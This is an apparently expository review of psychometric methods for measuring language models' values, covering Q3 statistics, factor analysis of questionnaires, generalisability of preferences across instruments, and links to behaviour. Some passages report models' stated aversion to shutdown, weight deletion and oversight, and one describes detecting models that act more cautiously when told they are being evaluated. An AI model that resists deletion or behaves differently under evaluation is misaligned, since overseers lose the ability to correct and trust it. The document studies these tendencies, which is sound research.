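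The contextual-harm factor rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so their correlation of 0.58 may partly reflect the scoring method. Having a judge model score the same responses would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks are correlated, and that it is unclear from their data whether there are two factors or three.

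### Models from the same family

All these calculations treat the models as independent respondents, but many are versions of one another. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking one model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add independent respondents.

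They also found signs that related models answer alike in results from several thousand models on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. In high school government and politics, models with similar estimated ability fell into separate bands according to the average probability they gave to correct answers. One band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands almost merged when the analysis gave less weight to questions that only weakly track ability, which suggests that related models deviate from the fitted trait's predictions on the same questions.

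This makes chance correlations much larger. With 200 independent models, Q3 has a standard error of about 0.07. If the 200 models instead come from 10 families of 20, and 70 per cent of the variance in each question's residuals lies between families, the standard error is about 0.23, the same as for about 19 independent models. Simulating independent respondents, as Christensen's team and Yazdani's team did, would give critical values that are far too low for such data.

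A single model family can also create a cluster. Suppose the fitted trait predicts a 60 per cent chance of the honest answer for every model on each honesty question. If 20 models out of 100 come from a developer that trained them to always give the honest answer, and the other 80 give it at random half the time, the residuals on any two honesty questions have a correlation of 0.17. The cluster reflects a real difference between models, but that difference comes from one developer's training, and the other models do not vary on it.

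Researchers can check for this by leaving out one family at a time, or by keeping one model from each. They could also resample whole families when calculating uncertainty, much as Plisiecki and colleagues resample whole questionnaires to allow for related questions. Li and colleagues ran a related check on ARC, a science benchmark, by leaving all 321 Mixtral models out of the fit. The error in reconstructing a model's accuracy rose only from about 3 to 4.5 percentage points. This is reassuring about the questions' estimated difficulty, but it does not show whether the high Q3 values would stay high.

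### What a cluster implies about values

If the honesty cluster survives rewording and a change of scoring method, and appears across several model families, then models differ in honesty in a way that their general willingness to accept control does not predict. Two models with the same overall score could then treat their operators very differently, so a developer should report honesty separately. With a Q3 of 0.2, though, the extra trait would account for only about a fifth of the variation in each honesty question that the general trait leaves unexplained.

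Models with consistent rankings can still differ from one another in two respects, so the cluster would not show that any model has conflicting values. The absence of a cluster would not show that the models lack a value either, because Q3 depends entirely on differences between them. If every developer trained its models to be equally honest, the honesty questions would not form a cluster. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, like many test designers, remove questions that all models answer alike.

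Q3 can also miss a single unusual model among hundreds. Person-fit statistics are better suited to this, because they measure how plausible one model's whole pattern of answers is given its score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With the false-alarm rate set at 10 per cent, the statistic flagged 90 per cent of the runs when the instruction applied to only one category of harm, and 97 per cent when it applied only after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35 per cent when the instruction applied to every question, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher score.

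## Fifty models and 45 questionnaires: what a dominant factor means

A high Q3 shows that one trait is not enough to explain the answers. A researcher can also start without assuming any trait and ask how many dimensions the answers contain. Plisiecki and colleagues did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects from anxiety to moral values. One dimension accounted for nearly half of the variance in the models' scores, and it seems to reflect how models describe themselves more than what they value.

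### Finding dimensions in a table of answers

Take a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rescaled answer to question $j$, and the squares of the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the model's score on the first component is

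$$\Pi_m = \sum_j w_j z_{mj}.$$

The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. When every pair of the $p$ columns has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component explains a share of $(1 + (p-1)r)/p$ of the total variance. For three questions with correlations of 0.6, the share is 73 per cent. If the three questions are uncorrelated, the share is a third, the same as each question contributes.

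Factor analysis instead assumes that a latent variable $f$ produces the answers:

$$z_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + \varepsilon_{mj}.$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between question $j$ and the factor. Two questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56, the product of the loadings. Principal components summarise all the variation in the answers, including the noise in each question, while factors explain only the variation the questions share. With either method, the researcher has to name the dimensions, usually by reading the questions with the largest loadings.

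Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers need a rule for how many components to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same shape as the real one. They keep a component only if it explains more variance than its counterpart in, say, 95 per cent of the random tables.

### One component from 45 scores

Plisiecki's team first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model so that long questionnaires would not dominate the result. They derived the weights from the models' answers rather than the official scoring key. A model's score on the self-esteem questionnaire is therefore its position on a main dimension of the models' answers to those questions, and that dimension may not be self-esteem.

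In the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores, the first component explains 47.1 per cent of the variance, the second 12.0 and the third 6.8. The first correlates with 32 of the 45 scores at above 0.50 in absolute value. Some of the strongest correlations are with questionnaires on empathy (0.95), difficulty in regulating emotions (0.93) and the tendency to give flattering answers (0.91). Plisiecki and colleagues ran parallel analysis within each questionnaire but report none for this final table. In a table of this shape filled with random numbers, the first component would typically explain about 8 per cent of the variance and the third 6 or 7. So the first two components clearly exceed chance, but the third may not.

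The overall component explains 47.1 per cent of the variance in the questionnaire scores, but less of the variance in the answers themselves. For example, the first component of HEXACO, a 100-item personality questionnaire, explains 28.9 per cent of the variance in the models' answers. The overall component shares 86 per cent of its variance with the HEXACO score, so through that score it explains about a quarter of the variance in the answers.

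Models from the same developer can score very differently on the component. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Scores ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05 for Command R7B, a small Cohere model.

### Three tests of its meaning

The researchers calculated how strongly each item's answers correlate with the component and looked for a pattern in the wording. Models with high scores on the component tended to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset (0.82), but also that they consider the people they work with to be friends (0.81). Software that represents the meanings of words as points in space linked high correlations to bodily symptoms and distress, but this pattern explained only 6.9 per cent of the variation between items, even on the items used to fit it.

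Next, the researchers had the models answer as a typical human would. If models disagree about an item because only some will claim to have experiences, this instruction should bring their answers together. Disagreement fell by about 61 per cent on a typical item. Some of the largest falls were on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but others were on curiosity and persistence, which need not involve experience. The researchers then averaged each model's original answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had fallen further. This average correlates at 0.86 with the component. However, the correlation is weaker evidence about inner experience than it looks, because they did not reverse negatively worded items, so a model that gives high numbers to everything would also get a high average.

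The best evidence comes from three psychology students who rated items on six properties without knowing the hypothesis. Of these items, 289 could be matched to the component. Agreeing with items about inner life tended to go with a high score on the component (a correlation of 0.23 across items), while agreeing with items that make the respondent look good tended to go with a low one (−0.39). Both associations held up in a regression on all six ratings, and the other four ratings had no clear effect. High-scoring models thus seem more willing to claim an inner life and to admit unflattering things.

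Together, the six ratings explain 22.1 per cent of the variance in the items' correlations with the component, which is variation between items rather than between models. The students agreed very little about which items depend on specifically human circumstances, such as having a body or a job, so the regression cannot rule out that this dependence explains why some items track the component better than others.

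Some of the unexplained variation may come from the direction of the answer scales. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations, including "How I dress is important to me" (−0.82), belong to one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. In its standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers used that form and did not reverse the scores, high-scoring models agreed with these statements. Agreement would fit the inner-experience reading better than the disagreement that the published negative signs suggest.

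### A style of answering

Two models can have the same values and still get different scores on such a component. Suppose both would do the same things to help an unhappy user, but one developer has trained its model never to claim feelings. When asked whether they can almost feel the pain of someone they know, that model answers 1 and the other answers 4. Their empathy scores then differ widely, although the models differ only in what they will say about themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that training after the initial learning from text may produce the component, because developers want models that are agreeable but do not pose as humans. They add that models from the same developer score very differently, which is evidence against any deliberate policy.

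A simpler habit, choosing one end of the scale whatever the question, can also produce a general factor. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this bias from traits. Their method needs items worded in both directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with trait level $\theta$ and bias $b$ should average $\theta + b$ on the forward items and $6 - \theta + b$ on the reversed ones. Half the difference between the two averages, plus 3, gives the trait level, and half their sum, minus 3, gives the bias. Someone who averages 4.2 on the forward items and 1.8 on the reversed ones has a trait level of 4.2 and no bias. A model that averages 4.2 and 3.8 has a trait level of 3.2, close to neutral, and a bias of 1.

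Across many respondents, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so their correlation is negative when the trait varies more than the bias and positive when it varies less. Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Among 56 language models, they ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. By this calculation, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

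Most of these models were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters, and five gave every item the same number. Removing those five lowered the correlations only to between 0.55 and 0.74. The ten proprietary models were less biased, so the figure of 81 to 90 per cent may be too high for the most capable models. Still, this kind of bias would directly affect scores like those of Plisiecki's team. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, the official key cancels the bias, because a model that adds a point to every answer gains on half the items and loses on the rest. Weights estimated from the models' answers may not cancel the bias, because if it causes most of the variation, the weights will tend to have the same sign and the bias will add up.

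A tendency to choose high numbers cannot fully explain the component, because it would not produce the link with social desirability found using the students' ratings. An answering style is also not necessarily noise. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that profiles from repeated questionnaires contained stable information about which model was answering, although the profiles varied with language and answer format. Researchers may want to measure a model's answering style, which can be stable, but they should not report it as the model's values.

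### Other questions, other factors

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for the Big Five in the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different people, described by short statements such as "I love to hike." In human data, each trait's items load on a separate component, and reversed items load on it with the opposite sign. None of the three models' answers showed this pattern, though GPT-4's partly separated forward from reversed items.

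The answers still looked reliable by the usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the items of one scale agree. Llama 2's alpha was as high as 0.94, and researchers usually accept 0.7. But a statistical model with the five human factors fitted Llama 2's answers very badly, with a comparative fit index of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard. Human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71. Alpha is high whether items agree because they measure the same trait or because the respondent favours one end of the scale.

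The rows in that study's tables were personas, so the result concerns how a single model varies when it imitates people. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the differences between 244 models. Four of the Big Five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, but differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. A dominant component can therefore describe very small differences. Rescaling gives every column the same variance, so the 47.1 per cent figure would be the same whether the models disagreed by three points or by a tenth of a point.

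Instead of using questionnaires, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, let models write freely. They then used other language models to extract the value-laden statements and judge which values each statement supported. They treated 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, as 693 subjects. Principal component analysis gave five factors.

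| Factor | Values with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity (0.890), empathy (0.885) |
| Risk-taking | challenge (0.812), boldness (0.804), stability (−0.701) |
| Rule-following | realism (0.708), order (0.694) |
| Self-competence | confidence (0.601), impact (0.527) |
| Rationality | objectivity (0.705), use of evidence (0.649) |

These factors look much more like values than a willingness to claim feelings does, and free-text answers aren't affected by a tendency to choose high numbers. But the steering prompts probably created much of the variation. If a prompt makes all 33 models bolder and less attached to stability, a risk-taking factor will appear even if the models are equally bold without it. The model that judged the statements could also create factors, for instance by tending to mark empathy wherever it marks equity. On data held out from the construction,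 the five factors had a comparative fit index of 0.68. This is higher than the 0.56 and 0.23 for two groupings based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, but far below 0.95.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, kept the questionnaire format but wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. The five factors this time were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and none was clearly related to the Big Five. Responsiveness is a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour Contreras set out to cover, so it too may partly reflect a style of self-description.

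### Why the number of factors changes

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Suppose models differ in two unrelated traits, and a researcher has ten questionnaires, each measuring one of them. Questionnaires on the same trait correlate at 0.6 with each other. If eight measure one trait and two measure the other, the first component explains 52 per cent of the variance and the second 16 per cent. If five measure each trait, the two components explain 34 per cent each. The models are the same in both cases, but only the unbalanced set suggests that one dimension dominates. Of the 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki's team used, 13 concern distress, emotion regulation or well-being and 11 concern values and attitudes. A set of only policy choices could easily have a different first component.

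Changing the prompt can also reorder the models considerably, even when the first component stays about the same size. Besides the neutral and human versions, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning came closest to the human experience. The first component was almost as large, at 41.3 per cent, but the models' ranking by weighted average had a correlation of only 0.48 with their ranking under the neutral prompt.

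Whether a factor appears can depend on which models are included. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the similarity between the old and new verbosity factors fell to 0.61, below the 0.95 that counts as equivalent. The other factors mostly remained when any one developer's models were left out.

Parallel analysis does not settle the matter either. In Contreras's data it suggested 19 factors, most of them small and due to the method of measurement, and Contreras chose five by comparing how well different solutions fitted the data, replicated and could be interpreted. Parallel analysis probably suggested so many because repeated answers from one model are not independent. Half the data gave 375 rows for 240 items, and in random data of that shape the largest component has a variance of about 3. With 25 independent rows, one for each model, it would be about 17, so a threshold based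 on 375 rows is far too low.

### One dimension between models, several within each

None of these factors shows whether a single model's preferences fit one scale. Suppose seven models choose between options A, B and C, and a researcher analyses models 1 to 3 separately from models 4 to 7.

| Model | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
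| 3 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| 7 | 27% | 27% | 12% |

Models 1 to 3 share a preference cycle, so no scale fits any of them. They differ only in how strongly they follow the cycle. The three columns are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and one component explains all the variance between these models.

Models 4 to 7 each follow a Bradley-Terry scale exactly. In model 5, for example, A and C have equal scores and both lead B by one unit. But knowing whether a model in this group prefers A to B does not help predict whether it prefers B to C. The first component explains 67 per cent of the variance between these models and the second the other 33 per cent.

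The component that Plisiecki's team found is just as uninformative about each model's own choices, because it comes from ratings. Like Q3, it does not capture what the models have in common. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on ten values from Schwartz's theory. The models clustered tightly, and most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92 per cent of that gap came from a shift in the models' average position. In a principal component analysis of models alone, rescaling the columns would remove this shift at the start.

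## Fifteen outcomes and five instruments: how much of a preference depends on the question

The factor studies changed too many things at once to show how much of a result comes from the instrument. In a one-author project for a research sprint in August 2026, Hung changed only the way of asking and kept the same eight models and 15 outcomes, which included shutdown, criticism and losing memory between conversations. Of what distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6 per cent changed with the way of asking. That figure covers only the differences between models, not everything a model prefers.

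### Putting five kinds of score on one footing

The five instruments are a forced choice worded as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, a request to predict such a choice, two intensity ramps (one graded in numbers and one in words), and a stated exchange rate. Hung ran everything five times.

To compare Thurstonian utilities, ramp thresholds and exchange rates, Hung standardised each model's 15 scores on each instrument to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes the units, but also each model's average and spread. Suppose three models each face a ramp for the same three outcomes. The first stops taking the points at levels 2, 4 and 6, the second at 4, 6 and 8, and the third at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. After standardising, all three have identical scores, so the analysis can no longer show that the second model tolerates more than the first, or that the third hardly distinguishes between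 the outcomes.

Standardising can also magnify noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer was exactly zero on 96 per cent of the exchange-rate questions, so its profile on that instrument comes from the few remaining answers. After standardising, that profile still counts as much as any other.

### Dividing up the variance

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits the variation in a set of scores according to its sources. For model $m$, instrument $i$, outcome $o$ and repeat $r$, the standardised score is

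$$x_{mior} = a_o + b_{mo} + c_{io} + d_{mio} + e_{mior}.$$

If every model rates criticism as more acceptable than shutdown on every instrument, the difference belongs to $a$. If one model accepts criticism more readily than the others on every instrument, that belongs to $b$. If the ramps make criticism look more acceptable for all models, that belongs to $c$. If the ramps do so for only one model, that belongs to $d$.

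| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome ($a$) | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome ($b$) | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome ($c$) | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome ($d$) | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats ($e$) | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The headline figure compares only $b$ and $d$, the two terms that distinguish models from one another. $d$ makes up 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6 per cent, of their combined variance, and $b$ makes up the other 12.4 per cent.

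Some of $d$ could arise because the instruments are unequally precise: a forced-choice score rests on 30 comparisons, a ramp score on only five levels. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed profile that determined its answers on all five instruments. The instrument's share averaged 27.8 per cent, with a 95th percentile of 36.5 per cent and a maximum of 44.2 per cent. In the real data, the share stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes whose ramps graded something other than intensity. The gap is large, though the simulated shares might have been higher if the simulated models had been as alike as the real ones, whose average profiles correlate at 0.62 to 0.95.

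### The models that dropped out

The analysis needs a score in every cell, and only five of the eight models had a complete set. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that could be scored. Answers from Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with different later training, often ran past the length limit. Llama 3.1 70B lacked only about five of its 375 scores, but the analysis could not include it either. A statistical method that allows for missing scores could probably have kept it.

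The results therefore describe GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They do not cover Claude, although Anthropic's commitment to interview models before retirement is one of Hung's main reasons for the study. The number of missing answers also varied by instrument. Across all eight models, 92.3 per cent of answers on the verbal ramp were usable, compared with 71.9 per cent for exchange rates.

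### From five instruments to 38

The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in a measured profile would reappear with new instruments and new repeats. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_b + \dfrac{\sigma^2_d}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r}}.$$

For five instruments and five repeats, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131, and $G$ is 0.348. For a single instrument used once, $G$ is 0.051.

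To reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, the two error terms together must fall to a quarter of 0.0279, or 0.00698. One instrument with five repeats has an error variance of 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619, and averaging over $n_i$ instruments divides this by $n_i$. Reaching 0.80 therefore takes 0.2619/0.00698, or about 38, instruments. More repeats would help little, since even unlimited repeats would still require about 28 instruments.

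The figure of 38 instruments is very uncertain. Hung gives no interval for the coefficient, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, the published variances imply a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.58. The number of instruments needed could then be anywhere from 15 to several hundred. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which also analysed five models in this way, reports a coefficient of 0.251 with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The finding that the instrument accounts for a large share of the model-specific variance is much more certain, because the same calculation from Hung's variances puts that share at roughly 73 to 99 per cent.

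The projection also assumes that new instruments would resemble random draws from the same pool as the first five. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* makes this assumption about human raters, treating them as interchangeable members of an infinite population. The assumption is less plausible for instruments, which researchers design deliberately and often copy from each other. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that such projections depend on the prompts in the pilot study, and recommends using them for diagnosis, not as a mechanical rule.

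### A model's own order, or its difference from other models

The coefficient's formula leaves out $a$, the order all the models share, so it measures only how reliably one model's ranking of the outcomes differs from the others'. Hung describes it more broadly, as the reliability of the model's ranking. A developer who wants to know whether a model objects more to deletion than to criticism has no reason to leave out the shared order.

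Including it changes the result considerably. The stable variance becomes 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. The variance that depends on the instrument must then include $c$ as well, and becomes 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. The instrument's share falls from 88 to 70 per cent, and the coefficient for five instruments rises from 0.35 to 0.65. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 11 instruments instead of 38. One instrument still measures a model's order of preference poorly, but the problem looks more manageable.

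The reliability of differences between models also varied widely by outcome. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient was highest for human oversight, at 0.894. It was 0.769 for criticism, 0.746 for the properties of a successor model, and zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. These figures are rough because they come from five models, and the interval for criticism extends down to about 0.1.

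As with Q3, the coefficient reflects only differences between the models, so a coefficient of zero does not mean that they have no preference. The models differed more over deletion than over any other outcome, but the differences changed with the instrument.

### Do the instruments ask the same question?

Nearly identical instruments gave similar results. Averaged over all eight models, the forced-choice and self-prediction profiles correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. With 15 outcomes, the interval around 0.01 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so forced choice and the numerical ramp could still agree to some extent. Hung had to write new wording for pleasant outcomes on the verbal ramp, and concedes that scoring them in the wrong direction could have produced the negative correlation.

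A threshold and a forced choice may also measure different quantities. A forced choice compares two outcomes directly. The ramp prompt instructs the model to maximise its points, so the threshold shows when an outcome outweighs both an extra point and that instruction.

Suppose the extra point adds 5 units to a model's utility. Any shutdown lowers utility by 6 units, however long it lasts, while a cut in computing power at level $k$ lowers it by $k^2/10$. On the ramps, the model gives up the point at level 1 for shutdown and only at level 8 for the cut, so shutdown looks worse. In a forced choice between the most severe version of each, the model chooses shutdown, because shutdown subtracts 6 units and the cut subtracts 10. The two instruments rank the outcomes in opposite orders, although a single utility function explains every answer. To test whether one scale fits both instruments, a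 researcher would have to offer the same levels of each outcome in both.

Sometimes, though, the questions clearly concern the same quantity. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had models advise a household on whether to support a tax for cleaner water. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first answers, even when the tax was 3,000 dollars a year and the household's income was 75,000. Yet its median answers were between 575 and 1,650 dollars when it was asked for the highest tax worth paying for a household earning 100,000. If the richer household should pay at most 1,650, the poorer one probably should not pay 3,000. A habit of saying yes is an obvious possible explanation, but Alexander and Kling had not yet tested it by swapping the order of the answers.

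Even a small change to an instrument can affect how well it agrees with another. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16 values, first by comparing them in the abstract and then by making choices in concrete dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained.

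Economists have found similar disagreements in people, who tend to favour safe options more when choosing between gambles than when pricing them. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that stable preferences can produce such a gap if one procedure is noisier. Someone who prefers the safe option might choose it 90 per cent of the time but price it higher only 60 per cent of the time. Under their strongest assumptions, only 20 per cent of 323 earlier experiments differed significantly from what stable preferences allow. But when they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. Hung's simulations already allow for unequal noise, so noise alone probably does not explain the results for models.

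### How many trade-offs are coherent?

Hung's numerical ramp comes from *Beyond Mimicry* by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), who reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Mazeika's team. They tested eight models on six kinds of outcome, such as deletion, oversight and free time, using ramps with 11 levels and 50 answers per level. Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 5 (10.4 per cent) showed coherent trade-offs and 26 (54.2 per cent) showed no trade-off. Four of the eight models had at least one coherent trade-off.

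To count as coherent, a model's rate of taking the points had to move in only one direction as the level rose. Sampling error makes this test hard to pass. If the true rates at two neighbouring levels are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, samples of 50 will show them in the wrong order about 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's response to deletion failed the test, and Mikaelson's team classed it as weak, even though its rate of taking the points changed by 100 percentage points over the ramp. The figure of 10.4 per cent is therefore probably too low.

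"No trade-off" is also ambiguous, because a model that takes the points at every level may care little about the outcome or may be following the instruction to maximise points. Either way, its choices fit one scale. Mikaelson and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues could both be right, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still never give up a point to avoid one. Hung collected data for repeating the coherence count on newer models but did not complete the analysis.

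Telling the models that this was the final round also changed some ramp results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thresholds barely changed, but GPT-4o's threshold for human oversight fell from 7.3 to 3.8. If GPT-4o were only protecting its future score, oversight should have mattered less in the final round, so strategy does not explain the change.

### The same question inside a news article

Hung kept the deployment context (the task the model is doing when it chooses) fixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied it. Five models compared every pair of 50 outcomes in five contexts: a neutral prompt, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models could reason briefly in context before choosing. They compared each pair 20 times per context, 10 in each order, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context.

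The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. As with Mazeika's 500 outcomes, much of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as nuclear war against a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation for Qwen3 30B fell to 0.42 between its two most different contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

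To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The median of these ratios ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged 2.47 across the models. Between any two contexts, the rates typically differed by a smaller factor, about 1.55.

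Some of this must be estimation error, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. If the true rate never changed but each estimate had a random error of about 20 per cent, the largest would typically be 1.6 times the smallest. Rates are especially unstable for outcomes close to "no change", since a move from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles an outcome's value without necessarily changing its rank. The researchers compared context with rewording and temperature only in a separate experiment, in which models ranked countries. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context had a significant effect in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording and 5 per cent for temperature.

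Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the preferences changed or only the model's estimate of what suits a Reddit post. Written reasoning seems to enlarge the effect, since the median ratio for Qwen3 was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without it.

### Telling a method effect from a second preference

When two instruments disagree, the cause may be a method effect or a real preference that only one of them detects. A method effect should recur when the same instrument is used on unrelated outcomes, whereas a preference should recur for the outcomes it concerns, even when the instrument changes.

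The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a test in 1959. One of their criteria, as *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets them out, is that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Here are invented correlations across many models:

| Scores compared | If the method dominates | If the preference dominates |
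|---|---|---|
| Shutdown on a ramp and shutdown in forced choices | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Shutdown on a ramp and repetitive work on a ramp | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If scores depend mostly on the method, a model that tolerates shutdown on the ramp also tolerates repetitive work there, and neither score predicts its forced choices well. Claude Opus 4.1 behaved somewhat like this in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues. Its choices did not change with the level of shutdown, capability restriction, reduced computing power or free time, but it gave up the points as soon as there was any chance of deletion.

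That exception could be a real aversion to deletion or a reaction to the word. A researcher could describe deletion without naming it, replace the points with money for a charity, and add related outcomes such as permanent retirement. If the model still gives up the reward to avoid these outcomes, but not to avoid criticism or repetitive work, a separate preference about its own continuation becomes the better explanation. If its thresholds for all the outcomes shift together when the reward changes, they mainly reflect how it weighs the reward.

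Hung's standardised scores cannot be used for this test because standardising removes a model's general tendency to accept anything on a ramp. Other researchers could start from the raw answers, which are public, but correlations across eight models would be too imprecise to separate the two explanations. Hung also planned a behavioural instrument but did not build it. All five instruments record a model's answers about what it would choose, so they could share a method effect that comparing them with one another would not reveal.

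## Fitted preferences and actual behaviour: whether one scale predicts both

To test whether a fitted scale predicts both what a model says and what it does, researchers need behaviour that can vary and a way to link it to the scale's options. Zhou and Ackerman found almost no connection between how much models preferred an outcome and how well they worked for it. Researchers who looked at which charities models recommend, or which topics they pick, found that these choices matched the models' preferences much more closely.

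### A preferred outcome as the prize

Zhou and Ackerman fitted 28 scales, one for each of seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned saving different numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The scales predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of held-out choices, with a mean of 94.4 per cent. Many of these choices were easy to predict because the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group.

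The researchers then paired an outcome from the top third of a model's scale with one from the bottom third. They gave the model the same writing task once for each outcome, which was the prize a sponsor would fund if the entry won. The prize might be saving 1,000 people of one religion in one prompt and saving one person of another religion in the other. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prizes.

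The judges declared a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage, but that alone is weak evidence, and less informative than the pooled figure, because each combination had only about 140 decided pairs. After the correction for 28 tests, the preferred side would have needed to win about 64 per cent of those pairs to show one.

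By changing other parts of the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman ruled out the possibility that the models could not write any better or that the judges could not recognise better writing.

| Comparison | Winning share of the side named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome, against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
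| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

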